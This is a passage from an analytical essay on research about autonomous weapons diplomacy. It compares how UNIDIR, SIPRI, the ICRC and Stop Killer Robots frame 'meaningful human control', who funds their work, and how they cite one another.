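The paper does not endorse or recommend the development, acquisition or use of autonomous weapons, but it is less neutral about where the diplomacy should go. It describes the direction recommended by the Secretary-General and others as clear: a combination of prohibitions and regulations. Its stated aim is to help states take "concrete steps towards an international agreement" on how to put this two-tier approach into practice. It acknowledges that the approach is not part of the GGE's mandate. The new mandate adopted in November does not mention prohibitions and restrictions either.

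UNIDIR favours making the two-tier approach work, but it is neutral about which weapons belong in which tier and whether states should use the tiers in a treaty or in a non-binding document. Its support for the approach therefore does not put it on the campaign's side. The United States, which opposes new binding rules, joined five other countries in 2023 in proposing prohibitions and other measures based on existing IHL.

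A critic of autonomous weapons might object instead that the compendium helps armed forces prepare to use them. One of its purposes is to help armed forces develop doctrine and technical requirements, and the suggested questions for officials include when these weapons would have an advantage over others and whether gaps in current doctrine would prevent their use. Participants can conclude that no autonomous weapon could lawfully do the job, but someone who thinks such weapons should not exist at all may find that the facilitator treats this view as a distraction.

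Bruun warned in 2024 that people could use scenario exercises, including her own, to "normalize the use of AWS", because discussing limits on a weapon can look like permission to have it. UNIDIR's compendium, published almost two years later, addresses the same concern but does not respond to her specifically. Persi Paoli and colleagues write that they included possible uses out of "analytical necessity", and that the scenarios do not assume an autonomous weapon would be necessary, feasible or lawful.

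This is a good answer about the authors' intentions, but it does not show what effect the exercises have. SIPRI's results are mildly reassuring, since its participants discussed in considerable detail an attack on civilians taking part in fighting and still rejected it. But they were mostly specialists with established views, and officials new to the subject might react differently. UNIDIR could find out by asking participants what they think before and after its workshops.

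The narrow scope of the questions may matter more than the realism of the scenarios. Bruun found that participants often mentioned ethical concerns but rarely explained them, which she attributed partly to the number of lawyers and the legal design of the exercise. She recommended using scenarios alongside methods that start from principles. UNIDIR's questions also focus on IHL by design. The compendium states that this focus does not make other law unimportant, but a government that used only the compendium could form a detailed view of what is lawful and still have little idea of what it finds morally acceptable.

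### Who pays for the work

Microsoft and the governments of Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom supported the compendium. The Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for SIPRI's 2024 exercise and its September 2025 report. The Dutch and Swiss governments have therefore funded both institutes' work on autonomous weapons.

These funders also have a stake in the talks. South Korea and the United Kingdom were among those that joined the American proposal of 2023, and a Dutch diplomat has chaired the GGE. None of the 14 states that proposed a draft protocol the same year, most of them in Latin America, helped fund the compendium, though that may reflect their budgets more than UNIDIR's choices. Microsoft sells technology to armed forces, so it has a commercial interest in what governments decide to allow.

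The ICRC also depends on voluntary contributions, mostly from governments. The United States was its largest donor for many years, yet since 2021 the ICRC has called for binding rules that the US government opposes. Stop Killer Robots asks the public for donations on its website. Its donors know what result the campaign wants, so its funding is weak evidence of whether its arguments are sound.

A list of funders shows who thought a project was worth funding, but it does not show that they influenced the conclusions. The ICRC's position on a treaty is good evidence that a major donor does not always determine the views of an organisation it funds. UNIDIR's compendium is difficult to test in the same way because it has no conclusions that a funder might oppose. Any influence would be more likely to appear in its choice of scenarios and questions.

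## How far do they cite and use one another's work?

UNIDIR and SIPRI both cite the ICRC, often for its views on the law, but they rarely cite each other. In five documents published between 2014 and 2026, UNIDIR never cited SIPRI, and SIPRI cited UNIDIR once, in a report it wrote with the ICRC. Citations don't show many of the connections between the organisations, though, because the same few experts have helped more than one of them with publications. The history of the phrase "meaningful human control" includes both documented influence and mere resemblance.

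### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In its second paper of 2014, UNIDIR credited Article 36, a member of Stop Killer Robots, with coining the phrase "meaningful human control", and cited the group's commentary on British policy in a footnote. This credit is strong evidence of Article 36's influence, since UNIDIR devoted the whole paper to the idea. Others had written about human control of weapons before Article 36 did. Experts convened by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control warned of losing human control over lethal force in a 2010 statement, and the US Department of Defense used the words "human control" in a 2012 directive.

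Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over individual attacks. UNIDIR noticed that many people left out "over individual attacks", which made it unclear whether they meant control over the weapon, over some of its functions or over each attack. "Meaningful" was also vague, and might refer to having enough time to cancel an attack. "Control" might require a person to choose every target, or only require engineers to make the weapon reliable and predictable. A government could therefore endorse the phrase and still want weapons that the campaign hoped to ban.

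UNIDIR nevertheless saw advantages in the phrase. Diplomats could discuss human control without technical training or guessing how robotics would develop. The phrase also left room for ethics, which a purely legal test tends to push aside. UNIDIR did not think the phrase necessarily needed a precise definition, because the law of war already contains undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering".

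The practical questions were harder. Autonomy is especially attractive to armed forces when an enemy has jammed their communications, but that is also when nobody can supervise the weapon. Machines on both sides might act too fast for people to follow. Some existing, largely uncontroversial weapons might also fail the test. UNIDIR listed several conditions that affect control, including the area and duration of an operation, the predictability of the weapon and whether it targets people or equipment. It had doubts about some of these too. A time limit, for example, would achieve little if the weapon reactivated itself at the end of each period. UNIDIR concluded that the phrase gave people a way to discuss the problem but did not solve it.

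UNIDIR also drew on the ICRC. In its first paper of 2014, published in May, UNIDIR suggested that governments stop trying to agree on degrees of autonomy and instead identify the "critical functions" that worried them. It acknowledged in a footnote that the ICRC had used this term at its expert meeting in March, for acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets.

### How SIPRI and the ICRC made it practical

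SIPRI and the ICRC held a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019 and published a joint report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a year later. In it, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) tried to work out what human control would require of someone using an autonomous weapon. They mostly used the term "human control" rather than "meaningful human control", and observed that the terms governments preferred all expressed a similar concern.

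They thought the user's uncertainty about what such a weapon will strike, and when, made IHL harder to apply in three ways:

- **Numbers.** Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, but the weapon works from sensor readings and calculations.
- **Context.** A house may be a lawful target while soldiers occupy it and stop being one when they leave, perhaps after someone has launched the weapon.
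- **Predictability.** Attackers must be able to limit a weapon's effects, which is difficult if its surroundings change or its software continues to learn.

The experts at the workshop disagreed about whether better technology could overcome these problems. Some thought it might. Others argued that IHL requires people to make the judgements however good the machine is. Both groups accepted that users would need three kinds of control, each of which has weaknesses:

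| Control over | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon | Limits on targets, area, duration and effects; a fail-safe that shuts it down | A target can lose its military status and look the same to a sensor |
| The surroundings | Exclusion zones, barriers and warnings | Hard to enforce where civilians live |
| The interaction between person and machine | Supervision, a veto, an off switch | People lose concentration or trust the machine too much |

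Landmines illustrate the second weakness. Fences and warning signs did not protect civilians well enough, and states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. Boulanin and colleagues illustrated the third weakness with two incidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air-defence systems hit friendly forces in Iraq. They attributed these to operators' difficulty in quickly regaining a grasp of the situation. A commander later compared the job to almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

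Extra staff could help. The report includes a formula from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. One drone with one weapon would need three people. Twenty such drones would need 41, which would cancel much of the personnel savings that make autonomy attractive.

Boulanin and colleagues therefore recommended combining the three kinds of control and tightening some when others fail. For example, if an enemy can jam the link to the operator, the weapon needs stricter limits on its targets and a fail-safe. They thought weapons aimed at people would probably always need close supervision, or even remote control, in which case the weapons would no longer be autonomous. They left open whether states should turn these measures into binding rules, non-binding standards or advice on good practice.

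Article 36's influence on the report is well documented. The report cites Richard Moyes's 2016 chapter "Meaningful human control" to explain how human control entered the international debate, and it cites several Article 36 papers elsewhere. Moyes, who worked for Article 36, also attended the workshop, and Maya Brehm, who had written for the organisation, reviewed the report before publication.

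There is much less evidence of influence from UNIDIR. Its 2014 paper had also discussed limits on time, area and targets, and Neil Davison, who wrote the joint report with three colleagues, had taken part in the meeting behind that paper. But the joint report cites UNIDIR only for a later paper on ethics, in a list of people and organisations that had raised moral concerns. The overlap could have arisen without influence, because armed forces already restricted their air-defence systems in these ways, and UNIDIR had looked at such systems, as had Davison and his colleagues.

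### What reached the rolling text

Governments have since written their own version of the idea. In UNIDIR's compendium, Persi Paoli and colleagues quote the December 2025 rolling text as requiring "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The June 2026 draft made the operational context one of the factors that determine how much judgement and control compliance with IHL requires. The GGE kept the general requirement in September.

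The December draft provided for limiting these weapons to military objects and to a defined perimeter. Both limits resemble ones in the joint report, but the ICRC had also recommended similar limits to governments directly, so the report is only one possible source.

Neither draft's formula includes the word "meaningful", and both tie human control to compliance with the law. Stop Killer Robots warned in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that the broader importance of meaningful human control "risks being downplayed" as a result. UNIDIR had made a related point in 2014, writing that a test based only on predictable compliance with IHL would leave out ethical and social concerns.

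Persi Paoli and colleagues also explain the background differently from UNIDIR's 2014 paper. They write that human control has been central to the debate from the start, but they cite the principles that the GGE adopted in 2019 and do not mention Article 36. This is normal practice, because a text agreed by governments carries more authority in diplomacy than a campaigner's briefing. It also makes the campaign's influence harder to trace once governments accept its ideas.

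### Counting the references

The table counts each footnote once for every other organisation whose publication or statement it cites. It includes notes to text boxes. It leaves out documents that an organisation merely hosts online, interviews in other outlets and articles in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, which is an academic journal. The campaign's brief has no footnotes, so the table counts its links instead.

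| Document | Numbered footnotes | UNIDIR | SIPRI | ICRC | Stop Killer Robots | Campaign members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIDIR's paper on human control, 2014 | 18 | – | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| SIPRI and ICRC's joint report, 2020 | 82 | 1 | – | – | 0 | 3 |
| SIPRI's policy report, September 2025 | 68 | 0 | – | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| UNIDIR's compendium, Volume I, June 2026 | 21 | – | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop Killer Robots' brief, August 2026 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

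The compendium cites the ICRC most often, but all four citations are to the same position paper. They support a short passage in the background chapter that describes the ICRC's concerns and the rules it wants. Persi Paoli and colleagues present this as the ICRC's position, alongside the Secretary-General's, and do not rely on it to show that any weapon is unlawful.

SIPRI's 2025 report refers to the ICRC three times, citing a different source each time: the ICRC's position on autonomous weapons, its database of customary law (rules that bind states through their general practice, even without a treaty), and the 2020 joint report. Blanchard and Goussac cite the database to support their claim that the bans on indiscriminate attacks and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering are customary law. Counting documents instead of footnotes would therefore put SIPRI ahead of UNIDIR in its use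 of the ICRC's work.

Blanchard and Goussac also cited the campaign and its members both for their positions and as sources of fact. They cited Human Rights Watch for its 2012 call for a ban and for its research on Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation in the campaign, was their source for the Dutch parliament's call for international rules in 2019. They used a 2013 campaign report to support their account of how Brazil and France helped to bring autonomous weapons to the CCW. Campaigners follow these debates closely, and researchers can use their records without sharing their policy position.

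UNIDIR's absence from SIPRI's report is more surprising, because Netta Goussac co-wrote papers for both institutes in 2025. She and Magdalena Pacholska wrote UNIDIR's *The Interpretation and Application of International Humanitarian Law*, the background paper that accompanied its regional consultations. The difference in subject may explain the omission, since the SIPRI report is mainly about diplomatic options.

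Persi Paoli and colleagues cite that review and thank Goussac for "extensive legal feedback" on the compendium. A SIPRI researcher therefore contributed to UNIDIR's work, although the table lists no reference to SIPRI.

The campaign's zero counts are the least informative, because its brief was a short appeal to delegates that linked mainly to news reports, UN documents and the campaign's own websites. Its one link to an ICRC site leads to the text of the CCW. The campaign and SIPRI both wanted states to build on the rolling text, but this does not show that either had persuaded the other, because 39 CCW parties had already called the text a sufficient basis for completing the GGE's mandate in a September 2025 statement, which Blanchard and Goussac cited.

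### The campaign's website as a library

Researchers also use the campaign's website to find other people's documents. Blanchard and Goussac linked to the site's copy of the statement that a conference of West African states adopted in Freetown in April 2024. The site also holds the campaign's early reports, including the one from 2013 that they cited. The campaign has a separate research site that tracks governments' positions on a treaty, and its August brief took the number of countries in favour from there.

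Hosting documents is useful, particularly for regional statements that are hard to find elsewhere, but it is not the same as intellectual influence. Someone who downloads the Freetown statement from the campaign's website is using the work of West African governments rather than the campaign's own. The campaign may also host a document because visitors will want it, whether or not its staff relied on it.

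### What the footnotes miss

Five documents are too few to establish a general pattern. They also have different purposes, and a policy report that covers history needs more sources than a user guide that mostly gives instructions. The table has no document by the ICRC alone, and it leaves out UNIDIR's 2025 review, which probably refers to the other organisations more often because it was meant to summarise outside views.

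Counting more citations would still miss what people learn from one another in meetings. Participants in the 2019 workshop used fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air to consider how conditions such as the presence of civilians affected the control they would need. UNIDIR's compendium takes a similar approach, but its first volume does not cite the workshop or the joint report, and it attributes the interest in scenarios to UNIDIR's own regional consultations.

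But two participants in the workshop, Martin Hagström and Rain Liivoja, later advised UNIDIR on the compendium. Liivoja had also reviewed the joint report and commented on SIPRI's 2025 report. Either could have passed on lessons from Stockholm. UNIDIR could also have developed its method independently, since armed forces routinely train with imaginary operations. The acknowledgements list the people who helped but not which suggestions were accepted.
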